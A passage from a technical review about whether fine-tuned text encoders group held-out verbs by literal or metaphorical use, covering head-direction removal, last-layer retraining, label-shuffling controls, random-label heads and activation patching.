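Training on several datasets at once helped. When Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, leaving HaluEval out, average AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, but hardly changed for the smallest GPT-2. These results fit the idea that the number of distinct sources limits transfer, as the number of distinct verbs might.

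All these models were frozen decoders, so the result doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning, but it does show how held-out verbs could fail. Their literal and metaphorical uses could form two clean groups, with the literal group nearest to the metaphorical uses of the verbs seen in training, and vice versa. Purity would then fall below chance. This failure is different from having no clusters and needs a different remedy.

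### Does transfer weaken with distance?

The main results differ in almost every respect that would matter for a comparison.

| Study | Withheld | Model | Trained on the labels? | Measure (chance) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Smolensky | Words | BERT-large | No, only new embeddings | Accuracy (50%) | 67–88% |
| Misra and Kim | Words | BERT | No | Accuracy (50%) | 70–93% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | Speech decoder | No | Accuracy (1.25%) | 11.7% |
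| Xu and colleagues | Product categories | Embedding model | Yes | Adjusted Rand index (0) | 0.92 |
| Muth and colleagues | Visual tasks | ResNet-50 | Yes, on other tasks | F1 (depends on number of tasks) | 86% |
| Cho and colleagues | Datasets | Six decoders | No | AUC (0.5) | 0.51–0.76 and 0.18–0.47 |

Ranking these rows by distance would be meaningless because chance accuracy depends on the number of labels. An accuracy of 11.7% is about nine times chance with 80 labels, but far below chance with two.

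Comparisons within a study are safer, and some show performance declining with distance from the training data. Cho and colleagues' probes did worse on FEVER than on TruthfulQA, and worse again on HaluEval. But Cho and colleagues suggest that FEVER is the closest to TruthfulQA partly to explain why transfer to it was best, so this isn't independent evidence that distance matters. Xu and colleagues' product model had a V-measure of 95.0 on new product categories and 88.6 on images of playing cards. On computer-generated scenes, the best version reached 66.5, still well above the untrained model's 42.1. However, the number and kind of groups changed along with the distance.

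In other results, performance doesn't simply decline as the material becomes less familiar. Muth and colleagues found no loss of benefit on new datasets, and on one of Vu and Shwartz's word-pair datasets, a new domain was easier than new words. How unfamiliar the material looks seems to matter less than whether the label still depends on the same features.

Metaphor detection would allow a cleaner test because the VU Amsterdam corpus covers four kinds of text, including conversation. An experimenter could fine-tune three copies of the same encoder, withholding some verbs from the first, all conversation from the second, and both from the third. They could then measure cluster purity for each copy on the same test sentences, using reference sets of equal size and label balance.

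The experiments with products and medical images are the most relevant to fine-tuned encoders, because they changed the model's weights to fit the labels and then examined distances. Both trained those distances directly, whereas a classifier head only needs the labels to separate along one direction. An encoder fine-tuned through a head may well group new items less tightly as a result.

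## Control experiments and tests that replace the head

Neighbourhood purity and the k-NN probe don't use the head's weights, but they aren't fully independent of the head, because fine-tuning adjusts it and the encoder together. If the head classifies a held-out use of "devour" as a metaphor and its nearest neighbours are also metaphors, the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

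As explained earlier, a linear head with two labels reads a single direction in the space. For a representation h, it computes one score for "literal" and one for "metaphorical":

z₀ = w₀·h + b₀ and z₁ = w₁·h + b₁.

The head's prediction depends only on the difference between its two scores, z₁ − z₀ = (w₁ − w₀)·h + (b₁ − b₀), so h affects it only through its component along d = w₁ − w₀. Training pushes the vectors along the same direction, because the gradient of the usual loss with respect to h is (p − y)d, where p is the predicted probability of "metaphorical" and y is 1 for metaphorical examples and 0 for literal ones. If this spreads the vectors widely enough along d, each vector's nearest neighbours will be those with similar head scores, and the k-NN probe will make the same predictions as the head, including the same mistakes.

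### Removing the head's direction

The squared distance between two representations h and g splits exactly into two parts:

‖h − g‖² = (d·(h − g))² / ‖d‖² + ‖h′ − g′‖²,

where h′ = h − (d·h / ‖d‖²)d is what remains of h without its component along d. The first part depends only on the direction that the head reads, and the second only on the other 767. This suggests a simple test:

1. Calculate d from the head's weights.
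2. Remove the component along d from every reference vector and every held-out vector.
3. Check that the head now gives all of them the same probability.
4. Find the nearest neighbours again and recalculate purity.

In the earlier toy example with a first number of +30 or −30, purity is 1 before the removal and falls to chance after it. The clusters are real, but the neighbours contain no information beyond the head's score. If a second number also followed the label and the head ignored it, purity would stay at 1, and the neighbours would be evidence of label structure that the head does not use.

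Removing any direction with a large variance changes which items are neighbours, so the comparison should include other directions with about as much variance as d. If experimenters standardise the vectors first, they have to multiply the i-th component of d by the standard deviation of the i-th dimension, or some of the head's information stays in the vectors. A head with a hidden layer may have no single direction to remove.

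The head's direction, d, may also differ from the line between the two label centroids. They should align late in training, but fine-tuning is usually short. If the cosine between them is 0.8, removing d leaves 60% of the distance between the centroids, and purity could stay high because the head was poorly aligned. It is therefore worth also removing the difference between the label centroids of the exposed verbs, which makes those centroids coincide. A linear classifier fitted to all the exposed verbs' vectors at once then cannot achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the vectors. Any label structure that remains must be non-linear or specific to particular verbs.

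### What remains may belong to single words

No published study appears to have run this test on held-out items. The closest experiment, by Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (*Everyone Was Right*, 2026), used pretrained language models without fine-tuning. They studied 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". They removed the difference between the average noun vector and the average verb vector, then trained a separate linear probe for each word to tell its noun and verb uses apart. In the last layer of the two largest models, the probes were 90% and 94% accurate. A similar experiment with subjects and objects gave 80% and 84%. With labels shuffled within each word, accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

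So much label information can survive the removal of the shared direction. But each probe learned from labelled uses of the word it was tested on, and a held-out verb has no labelled uses. Suppose that, after the removal, the verb uses of "walk" lie north of its noun uses, while those of "run" lie south. A probe can learn either pattern from labelled examples, but neither helps with a third word. Since the average difference across words is now about zero, the remaining differences cannot all point the same way. They could help with a new word only if similar words had similar differences.

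Word-specific differences between the two classes made up 2–8% of the variation among tokens, and the difference shared by all words made up 1–3%. Fine-tuning on a label should enlarge the shared difference, though nobody has measured by how much. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word's class had the same effect on every word. Networks with a non-linear layer still developed slight word-specific differences, which were detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

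In *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022) examined what a head ignores in image models. They trained encoders to give two altered copies of the same image similar vectors. The head, a linear layer, reduced the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 128 before the comparison. They then split each encoder vector into the part that the layer used and the part that it mapped to zero, and trained new image classifiers. On three of four datasets, classifiers were more accurate when trained on the ignored part than on the layer's output. However, the ignored part had many more dimensions, and the layer had not been trained on the class labels. A classifier head is trained on those labels, so the directions it ignores may contain less information about them.

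### Freezing the encoder and fitting a new head

A complementary test keeps the vectors as they are and replaces the head. Most research on this concerns spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning. In the image dataset Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything below the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the type of bird. This matched the best methods on the standard benchmarks.

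The encoder had evidently learned what the birds look like, although the original head relied heavily on the background. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this reading. It examined group DRO, a more elaborate training method that protects small groups of examples, and found that most of its benefit came from better weights in the last layer, while the features hardly improved.

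In metaphor detection, the verb corresponds to the background, because a verb's most common label is often but not always correct. The equivalent of the small corrective set would contain equal numbers of literal and metaphorical uses of each verb.

For held-out verbs, one could divide the 30 verbs in the metaphor study into five groups of six, fit a new head on 24 verbs, test it on the remaining six, and rotate. Only the score on the six left-out verbs would count, because a linear head can fit the 480 uses of the other 24 whatever their labels. Doing the same with the encoder as it was before fine-tuning would help to explain a poor result from the original head:

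| New head on fine-tuned encoder | New head on untuned encoder | Likely explanation of the original head's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Fine-tuning organised the new verbs, but the head misreads them |
| Good | Good | The information dates from pretraining, and the head misreads it |
| Poor | Good | Fine-tuning damaged useful features |
| Poor | Poor | No linear head can find the label from this many verbs |

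A good score in this test shows only that held-out verbs share a label direction with one another. The k-NN probe tests whether they also share it with the exposed verbs. Refitting only the cut-off would also be useful, since it seemed too strict for these verbs.

The third row of the table is a real possibility. As described earlier, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* found that full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image compared with training only the head. A new head cannot restore a feature that the encoder no longer computes. *Freeze then Train* (2022) describes another way a feature can be missing. According to its theory, ordinary training learns the features that matter only if they predict the label with much less noise than the spurious ones. If a verb's identity predicts its label about as well as the context does,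 the encoder may never learn to use the context properly.

### What later work changed

Some studies had reported that a new head helped small groups even when the data used to fit it had the same imbalance as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They used an image network on two datasets and BERT on two others, online comments labelled for toxicity and sentence pairs (MultiNLI). In each stage of training, they varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's and kept the amount of data constant.

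Retraining the head clearly helped only when the new head's data were better balanced than the original training data. With equal balance, the new head generally did no better than the old one. On Waterbirds and the comments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same balance. An older explanation is still partly supported. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining reduces the weight on spurious neurons relative to useful ones, presumably because the new data are better balanced.

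In the verb experiment, the original head learned from data with 26% metaphors, though these counted three times as much, while a head fitted to the held-out verbs would learn from data with about 50%. If the new head did better, the different label balance alone might be the cause. A fair comparison would therefore include a second new head, fitted to exposed verbs with the same number of uses and the same mix of labels.

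Hill and colleagues at first suspected neural collapse. They thought training vectors would shrink to the average of the majority group and bias the head, and that fresh data would correct the bias. They found no collapse within the usual length of training, or even after more than three times as many steps, and the spread on training data stayed within a factor of ten of the spread on new data. This fits the expectation that brief fine-tuning stops well before collapse, but the evidence from BERT is indirect. They analysed 168,960 numbers per comment, which equals 220 vectors of 768 numbers each, so they apparently included the vectors of all the tokens. The single vector that the head reads could have been more tightly clustered.

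A new head is also biased. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that linear classifiers rely more on directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Training usually penalises large weights, and a direction with little variation needs larger weights to produce the same score. Suppose one number is always +10 or −10 according to the label, and another is +1 or −1. Both predict the label perfectly, but the smallest weights that separate the labels with a fixed margin are in the ratio 10 to 1, and the first number contributes 100/101 of the score. If fine-tuning has stretched the vectors along the old head's direction, a new head will probably end up close to the old one. Refitting after removing that direction would show which other directions a head could use.

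Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which removes the correlations between the vectors' coordinates and gives every coordinate the same variance. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 13.5 points. Standardising each coordinate separately, which leaves the correlations in place, lowered it by about 10 points. With BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference. This may be because the spurious cue there, the presence of a negation word, doesn't dominate the variance as the background does in Waterbirds. Whitening is therefore a useful check for text encoders, but there is no good evidence yet that it improves them.

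### The controls, one by one

Comparing the fine-tuned encoder with its untuned version shows what fine-tuning added. The metaphor study lacks this comparison. Zhou and Srikumar included it in their experiments with BERT. For both versions, they searched over the same set of classifier sizes and averaged five runs of the best one, so better classifier settings are unlikely to explain the gains after fine-tuning.

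An encoder with random weights shows what the input and the architecture provide by themselves. This can be enough for a classifier to memorise each word's usual label. If the random encoder is also fine-tuned, the control instead tests whether the labelled examples could have produced the result without pretraining.

Shuffling all the labels in the reference set tests the procedure. Purity should fall to the share of each label, and a higher value points to a leak or a mistake. However, a complete shuffle is a weak baseline because it also destroys the link between a verb and its usual label, so a real score can beat it through memorisation alone. Shuffling labels only among uses of the same verb preserves that link. An encoder that grouped the exposed verbs' vectors purely by verb would keep its purity of about 0.61 after such a shuffle.

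This version is even more useful for the held-out verbs. An encoder might place "devour" near verbs that are mostly metaphorical and so predict its usual label without using the rest of the sentence. Shuffling the labels of the test uses within each verb would leave that encoder's score unchanged on average. Only an encoder that distinguishes a verb's metaphorical uses from its literal ones would score better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones. The test requires no new training, only the labels and neighbours that the metaphor study already has.

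Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one random label and measures how well a probe can memorise the labels of exposed verbs. The probe can't memorise the labels of held-out verbs, and no encoder can predict them, so average accuracy on these verbs over many random assignments must be 50%. A higher average would reveal a leak. A single assignment is not enough, because if the probe gives all uses of a verb the same answer, its accuracy on 30 verbs has a standard deviation of about 9 points (0.5/√30) across assignments.

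Splitting the data by item rules out familiarity with the item as an explanation, but the other controls are still needed because a random encoder may do well on new items if the surrounding words reveal the label.

### Several controls together

A study of engineering drawings shows how much the controls can change a conclusion. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of sketches made of lines, circles and coordinates. They froze the models and trained linear classifiers on their internal vectors. One classifier predicted the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Another predicted whether the sketch as a whole had too few constraints, too many, or the right number. For the relations, all pairs from one sketch stayed on the same side of the split. The scores are F1 averaged over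 the labels:

| Classifier input | Relation between two shapes | State of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Number of shapes only | – | 0.419 |
| Raw numbers, linear classifier | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Raw numbers, boosted decision trees | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Models with random weights | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

For the whole sketch, the pretrained models scored well above chance but only 0.04–0.05 above models with random weights. For relations, pretraining added 0.17–0.22 over random weights, but decision trees did about as well using only the numbers in the description. Pretraining therefore put information that was already in the description into a form that a linear classifier could use.

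Even these gains may be slightly too high, because the experimenters compared both versions of each model at the layer where the pretrained version did best on relations. They also used only one random version of each model.

The permuted-label control is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Liang and colleagues subtract the score with permuted labels from the real score and, following Hewitt and Liang, call the difference selectivity. For relations, selectivity was 0.558–0.597, so the permuted score must have been about 0.12, which is chance. A probe tested on new examples can hardly do better than chance if every example has its own random label, so selectivity here only measures how far the real score is above chance. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to beat because each word keeps the same random label in the training and test data.

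### Heads that learn random labels

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) uses random labels to measure memorisation during normal training. The researchers assign every training example a fixed random label and add a second head to predict it. Errors on the random labels adjust only that head, so the encoder learns only from the real labels. If the head can learn the random labels, the encoder's vectors must distinguish individual training examples.

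In an image model trained on about 1.3 million pictures with 100,000 random labels, the extra head reached about 70% accuracy. The head failed when the experimenters attached it to the same network with random weights and trained it separately, so its success depended on what the network had learned. Random-label accuracy in this model rose from layer to layer.

RoBERTa gave a different pattern. The experimenters trained the smaller version for 50 epochs (passes through the data) to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic, with an extra head at each of the 12 layers. Random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then fell, so the last layers, which are closest to the classifier, kept less information specific to individual examples, as expected if they gather examples by label. If the collapse were complete, no head could distinguish examples with the same label.

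The result is encouraging for label clusters but provides little evidence about held-out words, because the random labels belonged to whole questions and so do not show how much the vectors depend on a particular word. Fifty epochs is also far longer than most fine-tuning. RoBERTa's vectors already distinguish sentences before fine-tuning, so high random-label accuracy in the middle layers need not reflect memorised training examples. A version for metaphor could give each exposed verb its own random label and measure accuracy at each layer. If verb identity became harder to predict in the later layers while the metaphor label became easier to predict, the clusters would be less likely to depend on particular verbs.

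Becker and colleagues penalised RoBERTa for vectors that revealed the random labels. Memorisation fell in every layer, but accuracy on test questions did not improve. The same penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on a large image dataset and lowered it on a small one. The researchers suggest that memorising rare examples helps when the training data contain few similar ones. If so, reducing memorisation of exposed verbs would not necessarily improve the clusters for held-out verbs.

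### Predicting what classifiers will do

All these tests measure whether label structure is present, but not whether a classifier uses it. Zhou and Srikumar (2023), in *METAPROBE*, tested this by trying to predict classifiers' decisions from geometry. For each combination of task and frozen encoder, they trained 1,010 classifiers, from linear ones to small neural networks, and recorded how their votes split on each point. None of these classifiers was used to train the encoder, so their agreement with the geometry is more independent evidence than a fine-tuned head's would be.

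MetaProbe starts from DirectProbe's clusters and measures how a new point relates to the nearest ones, for example by its distance to a cluster's centre or by how far the boundary between two clusters would have to move if the point joined one of them. It never uses the numbers in the point's vector directly. For each label, it takes a weighted sum of these measurements, then converts the sums into probabilities. It is trained on random mixtures of real vectors to predict how the votes are divided.

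MetaProbe learned its weights from five datasets with two versions of RoBERTa, and the same weights worked on five other datasets with DistilBERT and ELMo (an older encoder). In nine of ten cases, it was more accurate than copying the label of the nearest neighbour, and it was never more than 3.5 points below a linear classifier trained for the specific task. The largest weights favoured clusters with nearby centres and counted against clusters that could include the point only if a boundary moved. The average distance between points inside a cluster had a weight close to zero. If that holds for metaphor, how tightly the exposed verbs cluster may affect classification less than where a held-out verb falls relative to the boundaries.

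The main results measure how often MetaProbe gives the correct label, although it was built to agree with the classifiers. On one task with DistilBERT, MetaProbe was right 75.5% of the time and the linear classifier 79.0%, so the two could have given the same answer on anywhere from 55% to 97% of the examples. The encoders were not fine-tuned, and the tests did not separate familiar words from new ones.

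Using many classifiers would still work well here. One could freeze the fine-tuned metaphor encoder, train several hundred heads on the exposed verbs, and count their votes on each held-out use. The vector probably lies between the clusters if the votes are split, and deep inside the wrong cluster if nearly all the heads make the same mistake. The original head cannot distinguish these cases because it gives only one answer per use.

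### Changing the vectors and observing the output

A more direct way to test whether a network uses the information in a vector is to change the vector and see whether the output changes. If the vector is the input to a linear head, the result is known in advance. Removing the component along d makes every answer the same, and adding a step of length α along d always raises z₁ − z₀ by α‖d‖. Interventions are informative only in earlier layers, where the rest of the network processes the altered vector.

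Amnesic probing is the best-known method. The experimenter trains a linear probe for some property, removes the probe's direction from the vectors, and often repeats this until no linear probe can detect the property. If the model's answers then change, experimenters usually conclude that the model was using the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues against this conclusion and includes a proof that the removal can fail.

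Removing a probe's direction can also alter a property that correlates with the one being tested. Suppose the tested property is whether the verb's object is abstract, coded as +1 or −1. One number in the vector equals this code plus random noise with a variance of 1. Another records, without noise, whether the text is about finance, also as +1 or −1, and the two codes agree 90% of the time. The best linear probe for abstractness then gives a weight of 2 to the first number and 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) to the second. Removing the probe's direction shortens the abstractness axis to 74% of its length and the finance axis to 67%. If the model's metaphor judgements change afterwards, the loss of either kind of information could be the cause. The metaphor study left the same question open, whether the model relied on a real cue or on topic vocabulary.

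Liang and colleagues tried to make three models answer "parallel" by adding the difference between the average vectors of two relations. This produced the intended answer in at most 7% of cases, no better than adding random directions. But the steps they added may have been too small. The largest had a length of 8, which would not reach the midpoint between the averages if they were, for instance, 20 apart.

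The models' own answers were also far worse than those of classifiers trained on their vectors. The models' F1 on relations ranged from 0.028 to 0.344, and Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. After light fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs, three of the models reached 0.637–0.699. So a model can hold information that its answers do not reflect before fine-tuning. With a fine-tuned classifier head, such a large gap between vectors and answers is much less likely on exposed verbs, because the head has already been trained to predict the label.

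Patching replaces a whole vector with one from another run of the same model, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a direction. Liang and colleagues added noise to the description of one shape, kept the cases in which this changed the classifier's prediction, and then restored the shape's original vectors at a single layer. At layer 4, this brought back the original prediction in 75–84% of cases. At the layer that the classifier reads, it did so in only 44–58%, probably because the noise had by then spread to the other shape. Some recovery at that layer is guaranteed, because the classifier reads the restored vector directly. These figures concern the classifier that the experimenters added, not the model's own answers.

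A fine-tuned metaphor encoder would avoid this objection because its trained head would supply the output. An experimenter could run "The committee absorbed the cost" and replace the early-layer vectors of "the cost" with those of "the water" from a matching sentence. If the final vector of "absorbed" moved into the literal cluster and the head changed its answer, the encoder would be using the object. Repeating this with held-out verbs would test whether the encoder uses their objects in the same way. Replacing the vectors swaps everything that distinguishes the two phrases, including their topic, so the experiment would need many pairs of objects that differ in abstractness but come from the same subject area.
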